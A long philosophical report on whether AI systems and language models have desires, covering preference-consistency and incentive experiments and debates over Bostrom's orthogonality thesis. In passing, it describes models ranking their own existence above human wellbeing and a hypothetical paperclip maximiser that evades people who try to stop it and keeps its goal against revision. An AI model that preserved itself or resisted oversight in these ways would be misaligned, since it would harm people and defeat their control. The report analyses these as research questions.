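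Since the third step is a definition, critics have mostly asked how much it covers. Soares says that chess programs want to win to some extent, because they win however their opponents move. But if you turn over the board mid-game, the program won't try to stop you. One reader of the post thought this left Soares with two unattractive options: either the program wants to win, and wanting in this sense tells us little about what a system will do outside its game, or it doesn't, and a system can plan well without wanting anything. Soares could accept the first option and say the program wants to win only within the game, where its opponent's moves are the only obstacles it can detect.

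Other readers replied that a system might achieve a long-term goal even if no central part of it wants the goal. For example, a very intelligent adviser could answer questions about which action would best achieve a given result. An engineer could ask it what to do next to build a bridge across a river, do it, report what happened and ask again. The adviser wouldn't have to foresee every flood and strike, because the engineer would keep asking. They could finish the bridge after some years without the adviser wanting it, since the adviser would have given equally good advice about how to knock a bridge down.

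The adviser can predict what actions will lead to, which a thermostat can't, but the engineer decides which results are worth having. If having a desire requires a system to combine these two judgments when it makes a decision, the adviser doesn't want a bridge, however intelligent it is.

A defender of Soares could say that the adviser at least wants to answer questions. A person who explains how to knock down a bridge may not want it to fall, but she has some reason for explaining it, because she could always be doing something else. It is less clear that the adviser has such a reason, since a pocket calculator also gives correct answers and we don't conclude that it wants to.

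If the engineer were replaced with a short program that repeatedly asked the adviser the same question and carried out the answers, the combined system would build bridges past every obstacle, so it would want bridges in Soares's sense. But the adviser would be no different from before, and the program would be far too simple to plan anything. Companies may be similar, since a company can pursue a larger market share for decades even if none of its employees cares about that for its own sake. So Soares may be right about whole systems that finish long tasks without help, but this doesn't show that the most intelligent *part* of such a system has desires.

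People can keep a system incomplete in this way by leaving a human in charge of the questions. In a later review of the post, another writer mentions this as one way to avoid building machines that pursue long-term goals by themselves. But the reviewer adds that investors who want a machine that could found and run a company see a system's lack of persistence as a fault and are paying people to correct it.

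### Model, assistant and agent

Language models are the most natural test of these arguments, because they can do many kinds of intellectual work and it isn't obvious that they want anything. But people use the same names for several different things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how developers make them.

The *bare model* is a large network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Developers train it by showing it the beginning of an existing text and adjusting the network to make the real continuation more probable. A separate procedure produces longer passages by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and running the network again.

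Developers train the bare model further to make a *trained assistant*, such as ChatGPT or Claude. People or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the network to make highly rated answers more likely.

A *language agent* is a program that runs an assistant in a loop, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It can break a large job into parts, try something, look at the result and try again.

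These differences matter for desire. When a bare model predicts the next word of an existing text, its prediction doesn't affect which word comes next, just as AlexNet's labels didn't affect which picture came next. So Butlin's reason for denying that AlexNet is an agent seems to apply to the first phase of training too. But an assistant's words become part of the text it continues, and a language agent can also change files and web pages. The agent resembles the adviser joined to the short program, except that training may have given the model in the adviser's role some tendencies of its own.

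### Choosing between outcomes

If assistants have desires of their own, one might expect their stated preferences to be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models for consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer.

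They asked each question twice, switching the order of the two outcomes. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent rather than as preferring the one listed first. They repeated the questions to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

Next, they looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for these probabilities. They assumed that a model's valuation of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ², in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution. The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher value on that occasion. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

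P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8, so the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. If the two averages were equal, it would give 50%.

No set of utilities can fit a model's choices if it prefers the parrot to the goldfish, the goldfish to a hamster and the hamster to the parrot. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also made more definite choices, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language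 models "in a meaningful sense". They found some of these values alarming, such as when a model ranked its own existence above human wellbeing.

These results are hard to explain if the models were choosing haphazardly. The models also can't have memorised the answers, since few people have compared a pet parrot with property rights for machines. But a system can rank things without wanting them. A wine judge can rank fifty wines consistently when she doesn't want a drink. A model could also give consistent answers because it had learned which outcomes people generally think are better. The unread table in the warehouse robot's memory is consistent too. To find out whether a model's ranking is a set of desires, one would have to see whether it affects what the model does when nobody is asking for its preferences.

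### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually put more effort into getting what they value. To test whether AI models do the same, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes the models had said they preferred as a reward for good work. They tested seven assistants: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

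Zhou and Ackerman first measured each model's preferences using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes concerned saving people of various religions and nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted the rest correctly 94.4% of the time on average. The models nearly always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. According to a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, they also preferred saving elephants to saving cockroaches. Some of their preferences were more disturbing. For example, they valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims more highly than Christians.

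The main experiment then had three steps:

1. A model entered a writing competition. If its piece won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as a conservation project to save 60 giant pandas.
2. The model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Everything else in the instructions was the same.
3. Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) compared the two pieces without knowing what either would pay for. They could also call a tie.

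The writing tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but telling the models to do their very best didn't improve their scores. They needed tasks on which a model could do better if motivated.

They also compared other pairs of instructions to check that their method could detect extra effort. In one, both pieces would help pay for healthcare at a children's hospital, but one set of instructions urged the model to take the utmost care and the other didn't. In another, the model was either a "world-class" writer or a "skilled" one. In the last, winning would either fund something harmful, such as research into biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, or fund nothing. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won,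 excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | All tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged to try hard, or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
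| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The models did better work when told to try harder and, to a lesser extent, when told that they were world-class. Harmful outcomes made their work worse. But the models wrote no better for outcomes they had said they preferred than for outcomes near the bottom of their rankings. Across seven models and four tasks, urging the model to try hard reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, while a preferred outcome did so in none.

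The lengths of the texts show the same pattern. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard, essays grew by about 17 words and failure reports by about 66. A preferred outcome added 0.3 words to an essay and 1.6 to a report.

A very small effect is still possible, since the overall interval reaches 53.6% and the judges called a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Larger differences in utility didn't lead to reliably more wins, which suggests that the differences weren't simply too small to matter. Models did no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. They could have done better, because their work for preferred outcomes was no better than the ordinary pieces that urging had easily improved. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

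A commenter on the post suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of competition. When the models reasoned first, their reasoning also showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. This is a good answer for these seven models, though a model could recognize that an offer to save pandas is fake and still be wary of anything that mentions biological weapons.

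### Reluctance and habit

The models' responses to the harmful outcomes may show that they have aversions, even if their rankings are not desires. If a person wrote a worse essay because winning would pay for a weapon, we would think she didn't want the weapon. Developers had probably trained the models to treat the outcomes Zhou and Ackerman chose as harmful, but the resulting state could still be an aversion, since people also acquire aversions from their upbringing.

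But the models could instead be showing something like a habit, where words about weapons make them write worse whether or not that would help to prevent the weapon from being funded. One could test this with a competition that funds the weapon if the model's essay loses. A model acting on an aversion to the weapon would then write better than usual, but a model with the habit would still write worse. Zhou and Ackerman didn't include such a competition, so their results fit either explanation.

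One result hints that the rankings themselves may have a similar effect. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in utility, the piece for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to the political policies, where the models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked very low. They didn't do better work for policies they ranked highly than they did with no outcome.

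Preferences may also affect some decisions and not others. Zhou and Ackerman mention another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. As with hunger, whether these preferences pass the integration condition may depend on which decisions count. A ranking that affects advice influences what the system does, unlike the warehouse robot's unread table, but giving advice is fairly similar to answering a question about preferences, so it is weaker evidence of a desire than extra work would be.

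Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison group, and it would help to know how people behave in the same competition. A conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she likes and clients she doesn't, and we don't conclude that she has no preferences between them. But her preferences show up elsewhere in her life, and it's unclear from this comparison where a model's would.

Zhou and Ackerman propose assuming by default that these models have no desires until there is evidence to the contrary, but they don't claim to have proved it. They say that they couldn't afford to test the most advanced models of the time, and that models might act on preferences in other settings, or on preferences nobody has measured yet.

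### Rating one's own motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models behave as if they have motivation. They tested five older assistants: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They compiled 1,305 small tasks and asked each model to rate how motivated it was to do each one, from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to tasks like explaining computer code and low ratings to tasks like counting from one to a billion. When Nahum and colleagues asked again, the ratings were much the same.

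The ratings also correlated with behaviour. Models did somewhat better on tasks they had rated highly, when another language model judged their performance. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41, which account for 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance. In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues asked models twice to pick one of two tasks and carry it out. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of about 12 points higher than the other.

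These results suggest that the ratings mean something, but not necessarily that the models *want* to do the tasks. Models would also do better on tasks they rated highly if the ratings were predictions of how well they would do. The post about Zhou and Ackerman's study makes this point in reply to a reader who thought the two experiments disagreed. Mastery, one of the five things Nahum and colleagues asked about in more detail, was closely related to overall motivation. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what it would lead to, so a prediction about the task couldn't produce the effect they were looking for.

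Some of the ratings seem to reflect human motivation. For example, the models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they couldn't do. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do various tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings for humans and 0.39 with their ratings for AI systems. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about human motivation from ordinary text, and about what people expect of AI from later training.

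They also put a sentence before the task to try to change the model's motivation. Promising $1,000, threatening punishment or describing the task as important all raised the ratings. Saying the task was meaningless, or too hard to be worth the effort, lowered them. The discouraging sentences also reliably made the models' work worse, while the encouraging ones had mixed effects that depended on the model and the sentence. In every model but Llama, the threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of earning it.

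The results of the two experiments therefore agree more closely than their conclusions do. In both, it was easy to make a model do worse, but incentives did not reliably make it do better. A model's work changed most reliably when the prompt more or less told it how hard to try. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is the opposite of Zhou and Ackerman's plea for maximum effort, and a model could respond to either by doing as it was told. The sentences about money sometimes did increase effort, which is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's results. But the two teams tested different models and offered different incentives. A prompt that mentions $1,000 may simply indicate that the user wants careful work, whereas one about pandas gives little indication of what the user wants from the essay.

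Nahum and colleagues define motivation by behaviour and say they don't claim it exists as an internal state. A model could have motivation in their sense because it had learned how motivated people talk and work. This might be enough for desire if desire depends only on what a system is disposed to do. Someone who thinks a desire must be *for* a result will find Zhou and Ackerman's experiment more informative, because they varied the result.

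### Do language models act for reasons?

Drawing on philosophical theories of the mind, Goldstein and Levinstein think that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that language models have internal representations. One of their examples is a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. The researchers then trained a second program to work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity alone, and it was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

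A system could represent a game board without wanting to win the game, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model's behaviour is organised enough for it to have desires. They consider interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's and Davidson's. On these views, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. One objection is that a language model can only produce text. They reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, and that some models also control robot arms.

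They think instability is a more serious problem. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. If a man said he wanted to move to Norway whenever you asked politely, and to stay at home whenever you asked abruptly, it would be hard to believe he had either desire.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model could have desires even if it seems to want different things in different conversations. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, such as to beat the user at chess or to write a good poem. Alternatively, all the conversations may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and a model that contradicts itself may be saying things it doesn't believe.

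The first answer makes desires very short-lived, but this isn't a strong objection, since a person with severe amnesia can want a cup of tea and forget about it minutes later. The first answer does less to explain why rewording a question changes the model's response *within* a conversation. The second answer needs independent support, because nearly anything a model says could be interpreted as an attempt to please. It would be more convincing if it predicted something surprising, such as a model giving up a correct answer because the user seems to prefer a wrong one.

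Language agents provide better evidence of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large job into smaller ones, write programs across many files, test them, and try something else when a plan fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes there is an error in one of the files and wants to fix it. Soares would presumably count this as wanting, since the agent keeps returning to the same target. Goldstein and Levinstein still give three reasons for doubt:

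- The agent's goals come from a user's instructions.
- It usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones.
- Its behaviour comes from several sources, including both phases of training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests, and no clear hierarchy of goals unites them. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

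The first reason seems the weakest. People often come to want something because someone asked them to get it, and an employee can be determined to finish a project that she would never have thought of herself. The test is whether the instruction becomes part of how the agent chooses. An agent that read its instructions, worked out which steps would fulfil them and stopped when the user no longer needed the result would respond to a change in the result's value faster than an overtrained rat does. The third reason is more serious, but it also applies to some extent to people, who have conflicting desires from many sources. It would be decisive only if a particular agent's behaviour were so disorganised that no set of desires explained it better than a list of its responses to prompts.

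Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They mention that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued more directly that language models have beliefs and desires, because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. That argument would apply to an ordinary assistant as well as to an agent. But the adviser that helped build the bridge also answered questions and made suggestions, and it could apparently do so without wanting a bridge.

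They think the question will eventually be easier to settle under representationalism, the view that beliefs and desires are internal states with the right causal role. Researchers can examine everything inside a language model, which they can't do with a person. They could look for a state that represents a result and test whether changing that state changes the actions the model takes to bring the result about. If the state affected only what the model said it preferred, it would be like the ranking in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

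On other theories, desire depends on something else inside the system. On a pleasure theory, even a coding agent that overcame every obstacle would want nothing unless it felt pleasure or displeasure, and none of these experiments tests for feeling. On Schroeder's theory, a system has desires only if it uses representations of results to drive reward-based learning. Developers train assistants with ratings, but the ratings come from outside, and the network's connections usually stay fixed once people are using it. An assistant can still adapt to what it reads during a conversation. If that adaptation isn't learning from reward, Schroeder's theory implies that the finished assistant has no desires, even if it plans better than any animal that has them.

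## Do these thresholds weaken the orthogonality thesis?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This can still be true even if some very capable AI systems want nothing, because a counterexample would have to be a level of intelligence and a final goal that couldn't go together. Thresholds for desire do rule out some combinations, and how much this matters depends on where they lie on Bostrom's graph of intelligence against final goals.

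### The bottom of the graph

The table is a small version of the graph, with invented levels of intelligence and only three goals.

| Intelligence | Eating sugar | Counting grains of sand | Settling Goldbach's conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 3 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2 | Possible | Possible | Too complicated |
| 1 | Possible | Too complicated | Too complicated |
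| 0 | No desires | No desires | No desires |

A possession threshold empties the bottom row. It applies equally to every goal, so by itself it wouldn't connect an agent's intelligence to which goal it has. Content thresholds do create a connection, because an agent at level 1 can want only sugar, and an agent that wants to settle Goldbach's conjecture must be at level 3 or above. But neither kind affects the top two rows.

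Arguments about advanced AI rely on the orthogonality thesis at high levels of intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in a typical way. It argues that developers might train a system to be extremely good at means-ends reasoning without guaranteeing that it cared about human welfare or disliked having power. This argument doesn't depend on whether a clam or a thermostat can want things. If functional integration takes only a few lines of code, the range of intelligence too low for desires is very small. If Davidson was right that dogs and infants lack desires, the range is much larger, but it still ends below the intelligence of an adult human.

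Some theories of desire require something other than intelligence, such as pleasure or learning from reward. On those theories, systems without desires could exist at any level of intelligence, and some language models may be examples. This doesn't rule out desires at any level of intelligence either. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference page, explains that the thesis requires at least one possible agent for each combination of intelligence and goal, not that every kind of agent can have every goal. If desire requires pleasure, the sand-counter would have to be a machine that enjoyed counting sand.

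### How much memory does a goal need?

Content thresholds remove more of the graph. Bostrom thought that complex motivations would need a lot of memory, and we can calculate how much in a simple case. Suppose someone ranks holidays by whether they are warm, by the sea and cheap. Three yes/no features make 2³ = 8 kinds of holiday, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to put eight things in order without ties. To store one of these orders, a system needs enough bits to distinguish it from all the others. For *n* features,

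bits needed = log₂( (2ⁿ)! )

| Features | Kinds of outcome | Bits for an arbitrary strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | About 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 8,770 |
| 20 | About a million | About 19 million |
| 300 | About 2 × 10⁹⁰ | About 6 × 10⁹² |

There are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so nothing could store an arbitrary ranking with 300 features.

Rankings with a pattern take far fewer bits. Someone who cares only about warmth needs less than five bits to store which of the ten features matters and whether she wants it or not. Her ranking has many ties, but a ranking without ties can also take few bits. She might prefer any warm holiday to any cold one, then use the sea to decide between equally warm holidays, and so on through the other features. There are 10! × 2¹⁰ rankings of this kind, so about 32 bits can specify one.

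Even the 8,770 bits are only about a kilobyte, which a cheap chip can store. Storing a list of outcomes and looking one up takes hardly any intelligence, but understanding the outcomes is harder. The blog post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons. The worm seems to have goals, such as staying out of very warm or cold places, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. More memory wouldn't help unless the worm could also tell jobs from other things and connect them with something it could do.

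An intelligent agent also needs to store fewer desires. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how simple goals combine into larger ones. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury wants to run it without getting injured. She doesn't have to store separate desires to train, eat well and turn up at the starting line on the right day, because she can work these out from her goal and what she knows about marathons.

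An agent can also save memory by referring to a goal instead of storing a full description of it. A robot butler might have the goal of bringing about whatever Nora wants. Nora's preferences may be very complicated, but the robot's instruction is a few words long. Does the robot then have all her desires?

The robot butler makes tea when Nora wants tea, and it would make coffee if she changed her mind. Her preferences therefore make a systematic difference to what it decides, which is what functional integration requires. But the robot wants tea only as a means to giving Nora what she wants. If she went off tea, it would lose interest in making it, whereas a robot with a final goal of Nora having tea would keep making it. The butler therefore has one simple final goal, even if it behaves as a robot with Nora's own goals would as long as it knows what she wants. Because it has to find out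 what she wants, pointing to her goals instead of storing them saves memory but requires more intelligence.

Bostrom mentioned that even a very intelligent agent may have a reason to simplify its goals. If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or computation and is very unlikely to affect any decision, the agent may do better by its own standards if it deletes that part. So a complicated goal still uses resources as intelligence increases, though a more capable agent can usually spare more of them.

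### How many combinations are missing?

Ten features allow about 2⁸⁷⁷⁰ strict rankings, and descriptions of 32 bits or fewer can pick out at most about 2³³ of them. By this count, nearly every possible goal is complicated, and a small agent can have hardly any of them. Lincoln Cannon made a similar objection, without the arithmetic, in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012). He wasn't sure he understood Bostrom's remark about integration, but he pointed out that innumerable purposes are beyond the capacity of any given agent, and he didn't see how that was a weak constraint. He added that many purposes undermine themselves, so an agent that had one of them couldn't go on as it was. In his later post, *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, he concluded that the qualifications "defeat the basic point".

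The count looks different if we start from a goal instead of an agent. Suppose that an agent at level 5 can have any goal whose complexity is 5 or less, an agent at level 6 any goal up to 6, and so on without end. The agent at level 5 can have goals of only five degrees of complexity, out of infinitely many. But a goal of complexity 5 is possible for agents at every level from 5 upwards. Cannon was right that most goals are impossible for any given agent, but people who worry about a superintelligence that makes paperclips start from a goal, and any given goal is possible at most levels of intelligence.

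The words "more or less" leave open which way to count. A commenter on Arbital's page thought Bostrom meant to exclude only low levels of intelligence, and on that reading the thesis already allows for content thresholds. But if "orthogonal" means "uncorrelated", content thresholds refute the thesis, because agents with very complicated goals would all have to be fairly intelligent. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that many people read the word that way, although the thesis is supposed to be about what is theoretically possible.

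Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, avoided the difficulty by defending a weaker claim. He said that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and argued instead that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes a goal that would fill five planets if written down, or one that the agent would need twenty years to check.

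Armstrong thought he could leave out less intelligent agents because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. If there are thresholds, this reasoning doesn't quite work. Making a mathematician stupid enough would leave her unable to want to settle Goldbach's conjecture, and might eventually leave her unable to want anything. But Armstrong's narrower thesis doesn't depend on the claim about less intelligent agents, so neither the possession threshold nor Cannon's objection about simple agents counts against it.

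*beliefs are chosen to serve goals* extends the objection to very intelligent agents. An agent is always smaller than the world it lives in and has to compress the world to represent it, so some concepts will be too large for it, however intelligent it is. If that is right, some columns of the graph are empty at every level of intelligence. An arbitrary ranking with 300 features would be one such goal. Armstrong's condition about feasible complexity excludes these goals. The goals people worry about are ones like making paperclips, and a paperclip is easy to represent.

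Content thresholds also seem to limit which goals an agent can understand, whether it pursues them for their own sake or as a means to something else. Arbital's page describes aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. People would know how to earn the money, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need no abilities that people lack. More complicated goals can be compared in the same way. Nobody could get a cow to work on Goldbach's conjecture by offering her grass, because she can't understand the conjecture, and for the same reason she can't have settling it as a final goal.

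Danaher was less troubled by the qualifications than Cannon was. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), he considered two of the three, integration and the wish to be stupid, relatively unimportant. He took the third, the limit on complex goals, more seriously, but noted that it applies only to agents of low intelligence, and Bostrom was concerned with superintelligence.

### Does means-ends reasoning already need a desire?

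Bostrom counted means-ends reasoning as part of intelligence. A means is always a means *to* something, so it seems nobody could reason about means without having an end. Intelligence would then include desire, and the two could hardly be independent.

One reply is that people can work out means to ends they don't have. A detective who doesn't want to burgle a house can still work out how a burglar would get in. But she presumably wants to catch the burglar, so her reasoning still serves an end of her own. The adviser who helped the engineer build a bridge is a better example, since it might answer questions without wanting anything. Anyone who thinks that answering questions requires a desire to answer them will reject this example too.

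Even if every intelligent agent must have some final goal, it doesn't follow that they must all have the same one. Every journey has a destination, but journeys don't all end in the same place. On Bostrom's graph, the requirement to have some final goal means only that every intelligent agent falls in some column. To show that part of a column must be empty, a critic would need to show that all intelligent agents must share a particular final goal, or at least that they can't have certain goals.

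Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to find a problem-solving ability that no system could have or acquire without *particular* final goals. The argument from means-ends reasoning doesn't identify such an ability, because an agent has to work out means whether its goal is to count sand or to cure diseases.

Other arguments that link intelligence to goals have the same difficulty. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect animals to care about things like food and safety. But bees and sharks need different things, and people can build machines that don't share the needs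 of either.

Michael Timothy Bennett, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, claims to prove the thesis false. His example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent that no real computer could run. AIXI's performance depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that interprets everything AIXI does, and a bad choice can make it perform arbitrarily badly. Bennett regards this machine as a kind of body. He argues that every agent's intelligence depends on its body, and holds that bodies are inherently directed towards goals.

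If he is right, we can't swap an intelligent agent's goal for another and assume that it will be just as capable. That is a real objection to the idea that intelligence works equally well for any purpose. But the orthogonality thesis allows a different body for each goal, so to rule out an agent that excels at counting sand, one would have to show that no body suits that task.

*emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts a limit on its own argument. Any agent that pursues a goal has to judge some steps better than others, so it will make value judgments of a sort. But these judgments are about the steps towards its final goal, and the agent need not have any justification for the goal itself.

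### Final goals without desires

This report has so far used "goal" and "desire" more or less interchangeably, but Bostrom's thesis is about final goals. He distinguished the two when replying to a possible objection. Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was wrong, a very intelligent agent might come to hold a moral belief that motivated it without any desire, whatever goal it had started with. Bostrom gave several ways the thesis could survive this. One was that an alien system might have nothing like human beliefs or desires but still pursue whatever goal its builders chose.

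Danaher called this argument weak because it assumes that builders could give such a system any goal, which is little more than a restatement of the orthogonality thesis. He was right, but the argument is still important for understanding what the thesis means, because it separates the threshold for final goals from the threshold for desire.

The threshold for having a goal could be much lower than the threshold for having a desire. Armstrong admits that it is very tricky to determine whether something has goals, but he offers an informal rule that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A thermostat seems to meet this rule, because it brings a cold room and a hot room to the same temperature. Smithies denies desires to any creature that can't imagine how things could be different. Both could be right, in which case a thermostat would have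 a goal and a jellyfish that felt pleasure but imagined nothing would have no desires.

A highly intelligent system could also pursue a goal without desiring it. A machine might turn all the metal it can reach into paperclips and evade everyone who tries to stop it, but feel nothing. On a pleasure theory it has no desire for paperclips, though it would still take metal that people need. Bostrom said he concentrated on instrumental reasoning partly because it is the most relevant notion for predicting what a system would do, and for that purpose it is enough that the machine reliably produces paperclips.

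This makes the thesis easier to defend. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* distinguishes an agent's internal goals, which it represents to itself, from "revealed" goals, which an observer attributes to it based on what it reliably brings about. An observer can describe a revealed goal in concepts that the agent lacks, so the agent's limits no longer restrict which goals it can have. But the post also allows that a growing ice crystal has a revealed goal, which is to spread. If that is all a final goal is, the bottom row of the graph includes many things that nobody would call agents. Limiting the thesis to agents' own goals requires some condition like functional integration, which would set a threshold, though perhaps a very low one.

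### Could there be limits at the top?

Since low intelligence rules out complex goals, Danaher wondered whether high intelligence might rule out some goals too. A possible example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom set this example aside by saying that the man could be intelligent without being fully rational, which Danaher called a dubious definitional game. Danaher suspected that if Parfit is right, it is because someone very good at planning couldn't maintain such an attitude, but he didn't claim to know whether a superintelligence could have it.

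Danaher also discussed nihilism, by which he meant accepting that all our desires and projects are contingent and open to question. If nihilism is true and becomes more obvious with greater intelligence, then high intelligence might be compatible with any goal. But he noted that a nihilist couldn't have an ultimate goal, which would mean that agents above some level of intelligence had no final goals. He thought that having other goals would presumably come to the same thing. One could also say that a woman who believes her love of chess is an accident, and who might give it up, can still play chess for its own sake, which is all that a final goal requires.

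An integration requirement could weaken the orthogonality thesis more if it excluded more goals as agents became more intelligent. In a simple agent, a goal has to guide only a few choices. A very intelligent agent may also think about whether its goals are worth having, and it may be able to redesign itself. If a goal also had to fit with its reflection and any redesign to count as the agent's own, some goals might not qualify.

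Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come close to this view. They accept the orthogonality thesis if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. But they think people who fear losing control of AI have in mind a general intelligence like ours, only greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was pointless, and Müller and Cannon would expect a general superintelligence to be able to do the same.

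Dung replies that being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to revise it. A machine that wants only paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it started caring about something else, so by its own standards the change would be a mistake. It might write excellent papers on ethics and still not care about their conclusions. People do sometimes change their final goals, but Dung suggests that the machine's goal may be more like a basic drive, such as the drive to breathe, which nobody decides to give up after reflection.

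This comparison is less helpful if Butlin is right that drives aren't desires, and people do sometimes fast to death for a cause. But Müller and Cannon would have to show that no highly intelligent agent could think carefully about counting sand and keep counting, not just that reflection can change a goal. People who reflect a great deal still end up with very different goals, some of them odd.

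*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that we shouldn't expect one to last. As the machine learned more physics, it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new picture of the world, and to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that cared directly about becoming more intelligent wouldn't have to do either, and might win. The essay admits that a machine with a stupid goal might take over before any rival could compete with it. Its argument is about which goals are likely to survive competition, so even if it succeeds, every combination on Bostrom's graph remains possible, though some would be rare.

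Arbital's page describes a possibility that would weaken the thesis more. It reports, with some doubt about the wording, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to only some goals being stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. For example, the goals might have to concern the system's own sensory input, because only those could be supervised well enough when the system retrained itself. This would restrict the goals that highly intelligent systems could have, and it might exclude goals that are good for people. But Christiano did not think this hypothesis was the most likely one, and the page gives no proof of it.

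A restriction of this sort has been proven for one design, AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It can only have goals about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it couldn't easily have the goal of filling the world with diamonds. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some other design can have that goal.

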